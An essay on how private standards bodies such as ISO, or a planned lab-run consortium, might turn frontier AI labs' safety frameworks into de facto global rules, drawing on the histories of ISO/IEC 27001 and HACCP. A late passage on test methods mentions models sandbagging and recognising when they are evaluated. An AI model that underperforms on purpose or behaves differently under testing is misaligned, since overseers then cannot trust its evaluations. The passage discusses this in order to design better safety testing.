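# How private standards bodies could turn AI labs' safety practices into de facto global rules

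## What private standards are and what the AI labs have to offer them

A private standard is a document in which an organisation outside government sets out how to do, make or measure something. Companies worldwide follow such standards when they keep accounts, protect customer data, check food and process card payments, often without being legally required to. A few of these standards began as one firm's internal practice. Since 2023, frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published their own safety policies, which describe the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find one. Could one lab's policy become a rule that its competitors abroad must follow?

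Much turns on the word "must", since a standard by itself binds nobody.

### Legal duties and de facto rules

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a treaty that limits how far countries can use product rules to keep out imports, distinguishes standards from technical regulations. Standards Alliance's *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (2022), a handbook from the US aid agency and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), quotes both definitions. A standard is a document "approved by a recognized body" with which compliance is not mandatory. A technical regulation can cover the same features of the same product, but compliance with it is mandatory. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) uses almost the same wording, defining a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is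 not compulsory".

Both definitions also require a recognised body to approve or adopt the text. A lab's safety policy does not qualify, because the company that writes it also approves it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) complains in *International standards and “private standards”* (2010) that any organisation may claim to have developed a "standard". But a looser definition is more useful for following a practice from its beginnings: a standard is any written document that sets out how to do, make or measure something, and that nobody has to follow unless something else makes them.

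When a regulation cites a standard, the standard becomes mandatory for everyone the regulation covers, as Standards Alliance explains. Market pressure can also turn a standard into a de facto rule, which no law requires but which firms cannot in practice refuse without losing customers, insurance or access to a market.

Information security is a fairly close parallel for AI. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon 2019) reports that ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, had nearly 40,000 certificates in 159 countries in 2017. Cloud providers including Alibaba, Tencent, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had adopted ISO's data security standards, so Chinese and American rivals were already following the same ones. The number of certificates does not prove that firms were compelled to adopt the standard, since some presumably found it useful and would have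 adopted it without a customer asking.

### The bodies that write standards

ISO admits one member per country, the national standards body. In richer countries this is often a non-governmental organisation and in poorer ones a government department. These members nominate experts, who write a first draft of a standard in a working group. The draft then goes to a larger committee, where each national delegation argues for a position that industry, government, consumers and academics have agreed on at home. Finally, the national bodies vote on it. ISO describes the result as a double consensus, between market players and between countries. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does similar work for electrical technology, and the two run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42.

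*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) calls ISO and IEC private institutions whose national delegations have equal votes. ISO dislikes the label, and its own paper argues that standards made under the WTO's principles of openness, impartiality and consensus deserve a different name from those of retailers or company alliances. That is a reasonable argument about legitimacy, but ISO is a private standards body like the others in the sense that it is non-governmental and cannot oblige anyone to follow its standards.

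Other bodies have no national delegations. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a board of appointed experts, writes the rules that companies in many countries follow when preparing their financial reports. In a consortium, the companies write the standards themselves. ISO traces information technology consortia to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when groups of firms, many closed to outsiders, wrote specifications mainly to compete with rival approaches. Many of these groups later opened up, and the industry came to treat some of their specifications as de facto international standards. Food followed a similar path in 2000, when the chief executives of food retailers asked for what became the Global Food Safety Initiative. In AI, the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) gives the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity as an example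 of an industry-led consortium.

An industry runs or funds a hybrid body, but a government has created it, supervises it or has given it powers. One example is FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have modelled their planned authority on FINRA, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The resemblance may be only partial, because The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies intended to set the body up without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. If they do, it will start as a consortium.

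### From a standard to a certificate

Buyers need a chain of checks to know which firms meet a standard. *What's the difference between accreditation and certification?*, from JASANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, explains this chain using milk as an example.

A dairy farm wants to show its customers that its milk meets Australian standards. It goes to a certification body, a separate organisation that compares what the farm does with what the standard requires. This comparison, an audit in the broad sense, may involve testing samples in a laboratory, inspecting the dairy or checking its records. If the evidence is good enough, the certification body issues a certificate, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements.

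Only a third party can certify, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong points out. If the farm tested its own milk and published the results, or a supermarket sent its own inspectors, that would not be certification.

The customer now has to trust a certifier they may never have heard of. Accreditation bodies address this by examining certification bodies and approving those that are fit for the work. JASANZ accredits certifiers but never certifies, so it does not inspect the milk. UKAS, its British counterpart, says in *Accredited conformity assessment* (2022) that the purpose of accreditation is to assure that assessors are competent, impartial and consistent, and warns that without it the confidence a declaration deserves "can vary enormously". ISO writes standards for certifiers to follow, but it does not test, certify or accredit.

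A certificate shows only that the standard was met, so if the milk standard leaves out a contaminant, a competent auditor with an impeccable accreditor will still certify milk that contains it. The same limit applies to AI, where a chain of this kind already exists for one standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to have management practices for assessing and reducing the risks of its AI systems, and ICC notes that independent auditors can verify compliance. These auditors check how the organisation manages risk, so passing the audit does not show that a particular model is safe.

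### What the labs have written so far

The labs could offer a standards body their frontier safety frameworks. In these published policies, a company names an ability that could lead to severe harm, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. The company also sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough, and commits to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it, such as tighter security against theft of the model or limits on who may use it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at an international summit in Seoul to write such policies. By December 2025, four more had made the same promise and twelve companies had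 published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The practice of publishing safety frameworks has already crossed borders, at first without any law requiring it. The twelve companies with frameworks that METR (2025) listed in March of that year included Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also names six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework, among them Mistral in France and Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI in China. A public promise had not been enough to make these companies publish, and a global rule would have to reach foreign competitors like them.

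The twelve share a format, but not a single rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that Nvidia and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields of use, while others concentrate on catastrophe, and that xAI and Magic rely much more heavily than most on numerical benchmarks. The documents also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, whereas ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years.

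### The early case for AI standards

In 2019, four years before the first framework, Peter Cihon, then a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued for taking AI safety to the standards bodies. He saw no need for a new institution to set ground rules for AI developers, because ISO and IEC already knew how to get experts to agree on standards. He added that governments, treaties and large companies had ways of enforcing these "nominally voluntary" standards.

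One of these mechanisms starts when a large country makes a standard compulsory. A multinational may find it cheapest to comply everywhere, and once it has paid to do so, it has a reason to lobby other governments to impose the same rule on its rivals. Cihon's example is DuPont, which pressed for a global agreement to ban ozone-depleting chemicals after facing American limits on them. A lab under a strict safety rule at home might come to want the same rule for everyone else, for commercial reasons as much as for safety.

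Cihon distinguished standards that spread without enforcement from those that need it. Phone makers want a common protocol because a phone is worth more if it can call other phones. A standard against pollution needs someone to enforce it, because the polluter saves money while other people suffer. He also separated standards for products from standards for processes, meaning the way an organisation works. Safety in AI research falls into the harder category in both cases. It is a process largely out of customers' sight, and much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm that pays for it. He thought a standard for it unlikely to emerge "without concerted effort from the AI community", and he noted that the WTO's rules would not help to spread one, since they cover only products and the processes related to them.

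ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, was a partly encouraging precedent. In 2017 it had over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certification could cost $100,000 or more per facility. Firms will evidently pay a lot for a certificate that regulators and customers respect. Cihon added that the standard had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems, and that people should expect no more of AI standards.

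In his sketch of a safety standard, one document would define high-risk projects or sort them into categories of risk, another would set out the precautions for each risk threshold, and others would cover monitoring and certification. The sketch now looks prescient, because the frontier frameworks have roughly the first two parts, though each company writes its own. They lack a common text and a certifier to check that companies follow it.

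In 2019 Cihon found the leading labs "conspicuously absent" from the standards committees, with only Google and Microsoft on the American committee that feeds into SC 42. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that by 15 September 2026 OpenAI was saying that it and two of its main rivals were working on their own standards body. Cihon had mostly urged researchers to join the existing committees, but he also allowed for this route, in which an industry group develops a standard separately and later hands it to ISO and IEC.

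### The stages from practice to global rule

Before a lab's practice can become a rule in Paris or Beijing, someone has to write it down in a form that other companies can follow. A lab's framework records what that company intends to do with its own models, so a standard based on it has to state what any developer should do, precisely enough for an outsider to judge whether the developer has done it.

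The standard then has to become hard to refuse. A legislature may cite it in law, a government may buy only from firms that meet it, or an insurer may charge more to firms that don't. Without such pressure, a developer that dislikes the standard can ignore it, much as signatories of the Seoul commitments could delay publishing a safety framework.

The next step is checking, which certifiers and accreditors do in the milk example. A requirement is easy to accept and easy to break if nobody verifies it, and verification is harder when it covers a laboratory's conduct during research.

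Finally, the people and governments who had no part in writing the standard accept it or contest it. A Chinese developer may see a standard written by three American companies as a trade barrier. A European regulator may prefer its own standard, and a critic of the industry may doubt that companies should write their own rules. The stages need not come in this order, and the critic's objection can arise before there is a draft.

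## How one company's practice becomes an international standard

ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, grew out of a British code that the oil company Shell helped to write. Food factories in much of the world use a food safety method that Pillsbury, an American flour company, developed for astronauts. Both practices spread slowly. An international standard that auditors could certify organisations against came twelve years after the British code of 1993, and Pillsbury's method took about thirty years to reach an international body.

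### From Shell to ISO/IEC 27001

By the usual account, Shell gave the British government its internal security manual in the early 1990s, and the manual became the standard. Much of the surrounding history is well documented. *Introducing ISO/IEC 27001:2013 and ISO/IEC 27002:2013* (Nash, 2013) traces the standard to the late 1980s, when the Department of Trade and Industry saw that a lack of advice on information security was holding British companies back. *Resistance and power in a security certification scheme* (Silva, Hsu and colleagues, 2016), which draws on interviews with two of the original contributors, reports that the department, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and seven large companies began writing a code of practice together in 1993. BSI's *Information Security* (2002) lists BOC, BT, Marks and Spencer, Midland Bank, Nationwide, Shell and Unilever among the companies.

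Shell was in the group, but it is less certain that its manual supplied the text. According to TechTarget's short author biography, *David Lacey*, Lacey once managed security for Shell and drafted the original text behind the British standard. Ezingeard and Birchall's *Information Security Standards* names Shell, alongside "a number of major banks", but does not mention a manual. BSI lists Shell as one of seven companies. Lacey has himself credited Donn Parker, a security expert who by the late 1980s had collected about a hundred basic controls for a circle of companies. Shell's text may therefore have drawn on what several firms were already doing. The safest reading is that Shell contributed a draft, perhaps the main one, which the group then turned into a common code.

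The government backed the code from the start. In December 1993 an MP asked whether the DTI had written it into its contracts with computer suppliers. The minister did not say the code was required, but he said that a supplier's use of it would be "evidence that security is taken seriously" (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 December 1993 vol 234 c146W*). BSI published the code as British Standard BS 7799 in February 1995. Another minister later told Parliament that the department had "spearheaded" the standard (Hansard, *HC Deb 01 December 1998 vol 321 c124W*).

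Britain first submitted the text to ISO in the summer of 1996 and narrowly lost the vote. Some of the countries that had voted in favour adopted it anyway. Australia and New Zealand replaced the references to British law with references to their own laws and published the result as a national standard. The Netherlands opened a certification scheme in early 1997, before Britain had one.

Certification showed that the code gave assessors no clear basis for passing or failing a firm. It described more than a hundred controls, such as virus detection and staff training, but a firm could sensibly choose others. To fix this, BSI wrote Part 2, which set out what a firm's system for managing security had to contain, including ways of checking whether the controls worked and correcting them if they didn't. BSI dates Part 2 to February 1998, as do Silva and colleagues, but Nash says 1999 and Humphries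 (2024), in *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards*, says 1997.

In October 1999 BSI submitted a revised Part 1 to ISO and IEC, which published it in December 2000 as ISO/IEC 17799. Part 2 did not become an international standard until 2005, as ISO/IEC 27001. Firms now seek certificates for the management system in Part 2, which BSI added later. Shell has a weaker claim to being the source of that system than of the list of controls in Part 1.

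### From astronaut food to food law

Pillsbury's method is called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point, or HACCP. A producer identifies what could contaminate a food at each step of production and picks the points where it can prevent or remove the danger. It then monitors those points and keeps records.

NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* describes how the team feeding the Gemini astronauts in the early 1960s tested the finished food, destroying one batch after another. From 1963 the Apollo programme gave all its contractors guidelines for finding and controlling possible points of failure. The guidelines drew on a military method for analysing equipment. Howard Bauman, a microbiologist at Pillsbury, and Paul Lachance of NASA applied them to food, with help from the US Army's Natick laboratories. Pillsbury was therefore adapting ideas from its customer, NASA,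 as well as inventing its own. Food Engineering (2017) dates HACCP to 1959, which may be when the collaboration began, but on NASA's account the method took shape later.

Bauman's team then applied HACCP to Pillsbury's commercial foods in response to glass found in the company's farina, a cereal commonly fed to infants, according to Food Safety Magazine. Food Safety News reports that the company presented the system at a national conference in Denver in April 1971.

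Other companies showed little interest until that summer, when canned soup caused fatal botulism. The canners' own trade association asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for regulations, and the FDA asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors. The reference list of Bauman (1992), in *Introduction to HACCP*, includes two 1973 documents that support this part of the account: a Pillsbury text on HACCP produced under an FDA contract, and the FDA's rules for canned food.

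For about twenty years, the canners were the only American producers under such a rule. In 1980, several federal agencies asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to convene an expert panel. The panel endorsed HACCP and recommended making it compulsory for all food processors, according to Food Quality & Safety. A federal advisory committee published a set of HACCP principles in 1989 and revised it in 1992. By then there were seven principles, up from the three that NASA and Pillsbury had started with.

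HACCP became international through the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two United Nations agencies set up to write food standards. *Historical View* (2006), a chronology on a food safety blog, dates the Codex guidelines to 1993. Food Engineering adds that the American committee and Codex harmonised their principles in 1997. Neither explains how the Codex drafters used the American text, so this is the least documented step in the history. HACCP is good evidence that a company's practice can become a global rule, but it became one through an intergovernmental body rather than a private standards body.

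The United States and the European Union then wrote HACCP into law. After an outbreak of *E. coli* in 1993, the American meat and poultry industries lobbied for regulation to win back consumers. Within a decade the United States required HACCP for meat, poultry, seafood and juice. A 2011 act extended similar duties to most other food producers and required importers to check that their foreign suppliers complied. The last businesses came under the act in 2018. The European Union passed a directive on food hygiene in 1993 that drew on HACCP, and replaced it with Regulation 852/2004. Article 5 requires food businesses other than farms to maintain procedures based on the HACCP principles, and the regulation's preamble says that these requirements should take account of Codex.

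### ISO's procedure, stage by stage

A company cannot submit its practice to ISO as a proposed standard on its own. It normally works through a national standards body, and the countries that matter most are the participating members of the relevant committee, which commit to voting and contributing to its work. The information security committee, SC 27, had 18 participating members in 1990 and has 55 now (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). The ISO/IEC Directives, the joint rulebook of ISO and IEC, set out the rules for each stage of developing a standard.

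| Stage | What happens | What it takes to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another authorised proposer asks for a new standard | Two thirds of the participating members that vote, and four or five of them willing to supply experts, depending on the committee's size |
| Working group | Experts write a working draft | Agreement that the draft is ready for the committee |
| Committee draft | The participating members send comments and the drafters respond | Consensus or, if that is in doubt, two thirds of the participating members that vote |
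| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote on the draft, over twelve weeks | Two thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final approval | National bodies vote yes or no on the finished text, over eight weeks | The same two tests as at enquiry |
| Publication | ISO corrects and publishes the text | No further vote |

A committee can skip the committee draft, and it can skip the final vote if the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes.

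To pass the enquiry vote, a draft needs at least two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Abstentions don't count in either test. The second test is often harder to meet. If 45 participating members vote and nobody else does, 30 votes in favour would satisfy the first test, but the other 15 would be a third of all votes, so the draft would fail. It would need at least 34 votes in favour, which means 12 countries can block it.

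ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. Committees choose a target of 18, 24 or 36 months when they start. Much of that time goes to handling comments, since national bodies can object to individual clauses and the drafters must address each objection.

### Faster routes

BS 7799 went through the fast-track procedure on its second attempt. Under this procedure, a participating member, or an organisation with close formal ties to the committee, submits an existing standard directly to the enquiry vote, without a working group or committee draft. BSI's text went from submission to publication in fourteen months, with only eight minor changes after the vote.

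SC Media's *ISO 17799* reports complaints that the fast-track procedure left little opportunity to resolve conflicts between the British text and existing standards. Other critics thought the standard lacked technical depth. A fast-track vote is close to a choice between accepting and rejecting another country's document, which favours whoever wrote it.

Another option is a publicly available specification, a provisional document for urgent needs. A simple majority of the participating members that vote can approve it. It lasts three years, and the committee can extend it once for up to three more. The committee must then turn it into a full standard or withdraw it.

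ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology uses the same name for a different procedure, which is open to consortia. The committee first decides whether a consortium is suitable, based partly on how open it is and how it reaches agreement. An approved consortium can then send its specifications directly to the enquiry vote. SPDX, a format for listing software components, began as a Linux Foundation project and became ISO/IEC 5962 through this procedure in 2021. The joint committee also oversees SC 42, the subcommittee on AI. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could in principle use this procedure too, which would be a version of the transfer that Cihon suggested in 2019.

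A consortium can also publish its own standard without going to ISO. This lets it move as fast as its members can agree and keep control of later revisions. But no country has voted for the text, which makes it easier for a foreign government or competitor to dismiss.

### Who gets their way in the committees

The voting rules treat countries equally, yet firms from some countries regularly do better than firms from others. *The New Global Rulers*, by the political scientists Büthe and Mattli, tries to explain why. It focuses on fields where a single private body has no serious rival, as with ISO and IEC in product standards and the IASB, whose accounting rules have legal force in many countries. Companies in such a field cannot promote a competing standard and let customers decide, so they have to fight inside the committee, using technical language.

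Under this theory, a country's influence over international standards depends on whether its own standards organisations spread news quickly and bring companies to a common view. A firm that hears about a proposal early can shape the first draft, or at least object before the other participants settle on a text, while one that hears late can only ask for changes to what others have already agreed. Early information helps less if a country's firms then make competing demands, because this weakens the national position. Even a country with a large economy can therefore lack influence if its standards organisations do these jobs badly.

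Private bodies keep few records of who wanted what, so Büthe and Mattli asked the companies. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, their summary of the research in The Regulatory Review, describes surveys of more than two thousand firms in several countries and industries, and over two hundred interviews. They found that American interests tended to prevail in financial rules, where the United States had a single national accounting board to represent it and Europe had many national traditions. European interests tended to prevail in product standards, where European firms worked through a co-ordinated system of national and regional bodies while American firms worked through hundreds of separate standards organisations.

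This contrast is good evidence that economic power does not decide the outcome, because the American economy was the same size in both cases. It is weaker evidence that organisation at home was the cause, because finance and manufacturing differ in many other ways and firms may misjudge their own influence.

The history of BS 7799 fits the theory fairly well. ISO's first working party on security standards, in the early 1980s, had only five national members, and Humphries and Denis Willetts represented Britain. Willetts later chaired the committee that preceded SC 27. Someone with almost the same name, presumably Willetts, represented BT in the group that wrote the 1993 code. British firms thus had people who knew the international agenda, and the DTI and BSI had got them to agree on one text, but they still lost the first vote.

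AI safety does not yet have the single uncontested standards body that the theory assumes. If ISO became that body, American labs would work in product standards, where American firms have historically co-ordinated badly. A joint organisation could help the three companies agree among themselves, but they would still have to persuade the other American firms that help form the national position.

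### What the successful cases had in common

Both practices had been written down before anyone tried to standardise them. NASA had required Pillsbury's team to keep meticulous records, and Pillsbury later wrote its method up for the FDA. Lacey's draft, whatever its sources, gave the British group a text to edit. Each practice also had a sponsor with more authority than the company that started it: the DTI for information security, and NASA and then the FDA for food. In both cases, a suitable international body was already operating.

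Demand from buyers developed more slowly, particularly in information security. In a 1998 survey of a thousand British organisations that Silva and colleagues cite, only 25% had heard of BS 7799 and 5% planned to seek certification.

In April 1998, the DTI launched a strict certificate called c:cure to try to raise demand. Ordinary certification relied on accrediting the certifying company, but c:cure also examined each auditor. The department put £1 million into the project, and its former head of security policy recalled a target of 20 to 30 certificates in the first year. Certifiers issued three in 1999. The total had reached ten by July 2000, and the department ended the scheme that October.

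Silva and colleagues found several reasons for c:cure's failure. A rival certificate for the same standard was cheaper and more widely recognised internationally, and many firms found the choice between the two schemes confusing. Some didn't need either. A security chief at a bank said his company's contracts already required partners to meet BS 7799 or its equivalent and gave the bank the right to audit them. c:cure had a government sponsor, an established standards body and the same underlying document as its rival, but it failed because too few organisations wanted to pay for it.

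Demand did eventually come from customers. Ezingeard and Birchall interviewed people at 18 British companies in the mid-2000s, 16 of which had a certificate. Ten said they wanted a competitive advantage, and only one mentioned regulation. Many said customers in their sector increasingly expected suppliers to have the certificate. Most of those seeking an advantage sold IT services, and the researchers chose companies partly through their own contacts, so the findings apply more to that trade than to business in general.

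In food safety, the first buyer was NASA, which was also the inventor's partner and required its food contractors to identify their critical control points. Large American producers later adopted similar systems voluntarily and required their suppliers to do the same. But the industry asked for regulation only after people died from botulism and *E. coli*. The failure of c:cure suggests that official backing is a poor substitute for willing customers, but two successes and one failure cannot prove that all of these conditions are necessary.

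### ISO's pace and the pace of model releases

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If a committee had started writing a standard for testing such models that month and taken the usual three years, it would have published in March 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4o, its first models trained to reason at length before answering, and GPT-5. On the fast track, which requires a finished national standard to start from, a committee as quick as the one that handled BS 7799 would have finished in May 2024, four months before the first of those reasoning models came out.

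Food technology has changed a great deal since the 1960s too, but the original HACCP principles are still in use because they set out how to find and control hazards and leave the details to each factory. According to NASA, General Mills makes the same breakfast cereal at three North American plants, each with its own HACCP plan. Similarly, under ISO/IEC 27001, a firm chooses its controls after assessing its own risks. A standard for AI developers could likewise specify how to choose capability thresholds, test for them and respond when a model reaches one, while the companies kept the thresholds themselves in documents they could revise every few months.

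A standard of this kind would solve the problem of pace, but it would let each lab choose its own safety limits. An inspector can check the cooking times in a cannery's plan against the heat known to destroy botulism spores, but nobody has an equivalent figure for how much help with a biological weapon makes a model too dangerous to release.

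## How far lab safety frameworks can be written as standards

Some of the promises in the labs' safety frameworks are already precise enough to audit. Anthropic undertakes to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and anyone can check whether it has. It also promises further measures once its models "dramatically accelerate" research, but it revised its definition of that threshold twice in 2026 after people found problems with the wording. How much of a framework could go into a standard depends on how many of its promises are as precise as the reporting deadline.

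### The three frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise it, but was still applying it in September. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

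The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover chemical and biological weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include them. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, according to the summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, partly because it fell outside the company's definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

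Google DeepMind's April update added an earlier warning level, the "Tracked Capability Level". The company starts assessing and reducing a risk at this level, before a model reaches the more serious "Critical Capability Level", according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, reports that the framework also requires an internal body to approve a structured argument that a model is safe enough, called a safety case, before any broad release.

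| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Thresholds | One for each risk, except two for weapons | High and Critical | Critical levels, with earlier tracked levels in some domains |
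| Evaluations | A written argument about overall risk, using tests and other evidence | Automated tests, with deeper expert studies where needed | Early-warning tests within a wider risk assessment |
| Safeguards | Company plans, kept apart from recommendations for the whole industry | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Mitigations and security levels matched to the risk |
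| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| When it must hold back | In two situations that depend on competitors | Before release at High, and during development at Critical | Before broad release, until the body approves the safety case |

The companies have borrowed from one another. OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its own criteria for choosing which risks to track.

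The labs' frameworks also allow for what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's binding promises to delay a model depend on how far ahead it is and how careful its competitors are. Google DeepMind acknowledges, according to ConductAtlas, that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. Food companies' HACCP plans did not let them weaken safety controls because a rival had, but an AI standard would have to deal with such clauses.

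### What ISO's risk standards would add

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards. These were mainly ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. The study found much common ground. Both the labs and the standards-writers expect an organisation to assign responsibility for risk, assess it, act on the results and review the whole arrangement periodically.

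The frameworks were weaker on the reasoning that connects these steps. In the ISO tradition, the size of a risk depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. A capability threshold covers only part of this. A manager who knows that a model can help a novice make a known pathogen still does not know how many novices will try, or how many the safeguards will stop. Ziosi and colleagues found that the labs often did not state what they meant by risk, why they had chosen a particular threshold, or how a test result translated into severity and likelihood. Most frameworks were also ambiguous about, or did not explicitly address, whether the company would give the work enough resources.

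The ISO standards had different gaps. They were abstract and not written with frontier AI in mind, and committees revise them slowly. The labs, by contrast, had named specific dangers and tied them to tests and safeguards. Some labs had also set up channels for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly covers. They also provided for outsiders to stress-test their safeguards, which risk standards rarely mention.

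Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two, and some of their advice already resembles lab practice. They suggest that a future standard select risks by criteria such as plausibility, severity, measurability and immediacy. OpenAI uses nearly the same list but also requires that the risk be new.

The comparison covers the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and the labs have since filled some of the gaps. Anthropic's risk reports must now discuss the risk that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. Google DeepMind (2025) added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. Neither change specifies how much risk is acceptable, which ISO 31000 also leaves to the organisation using it.

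### Management process

How a company organises its decisions is the easiest part to standardise. Anthropic must share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and give its board quarterly updates on reported breaches of the policy. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. An auditor could check all of this from records and interviews.

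About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review is meant to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is roughly what a certifier does under ISO/IEC 42001. The company has also found procedural breaches itself. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that more time would prevent rushed work. Under an external standard, it would have had to record the missed deadline as a failure and ask someone else to change the rule.

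Differences between companies make a standard only slightly harder to draft. Frontier AI is the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google has many other businesses, so the same responsibility may belong to a chief executive at one company and a committee at another. A standard can require that someone with enough authority makes each decision and that someone else oversees it, without specifying their titles.

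An auditor could confirm that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had approved a risk report. Whether they were right to approve it depends on the report's evidence, much of which comes from testing.

### Test methods

The labs already agree on some principles of good testing. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may look harmless in a test until somebody finds a way round the refusals. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A standard could require all of this and require the developer to keep records that would let an outsider repeat the test.

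Specific tests would be harder to write into a standard because they go out of date. In 2026, OpenAI's upcoming Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports "contamination concerns", meaning that the model might have seen the material in training. The company's staff built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A standard that named ExploitBench would have been out of date before its first revision. A standard could instead require tests based on flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, a rule that would still apply when the benchmark changed.

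Precise rules can also come too early. Anthropic's 2023 policy required staff to devote 1% of computing power to drawing out a model's abilities, and to keep a sixfold safety margin between the models they tested and the danger level. A year later, the company removed both figures, admitting that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin and that existing techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. If ISO had adopted the 2023 text as a standard, auditors would have spent years checking a safety margin that nobody knew how to measure.

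Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. OpenAI lists this problem, known as sandbagging, as a research topic. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A standard can require developers to look for sandbagging, but it cannot yet give them a reliable way to rule it out.

Partly for these reasons, all three labs are moving from lists of tests towards written arguments. Anthropic's August report rests on eight main claims, including that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training a leading model with rewards) continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation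 and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

A standard could specify which claims such an argument must contain, what evidence must accompany each claim and who must try to refute it. But checking that the evidence makes a claim "somewhat unlikely" rather than "unlikely" would take a specialist, and two competent specialists might disagree. A standard could therefore describe in detail how to test but give little guidance on what score is safe.

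### Thresholds and stop conditions

Even when labs worry about the same danger, they measure it against different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help beyond the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A committee could agree on a common year fairly easily, but it would still have to define "meaningful" and "significantly".

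The thresholds for automated AI research are further apart. Anthropic's can be met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate. In the company's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

OpenAI's Critical threshold can be met if, for several months, a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's example baseline is a ninefold gain per year, so a fivefold speed-up lasting a whole year would produce a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently and OpenAI also has a lower threshold. But it suggests that two safety-minded companies can set very different thresholds when nobody knows which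 speed is dangerous.

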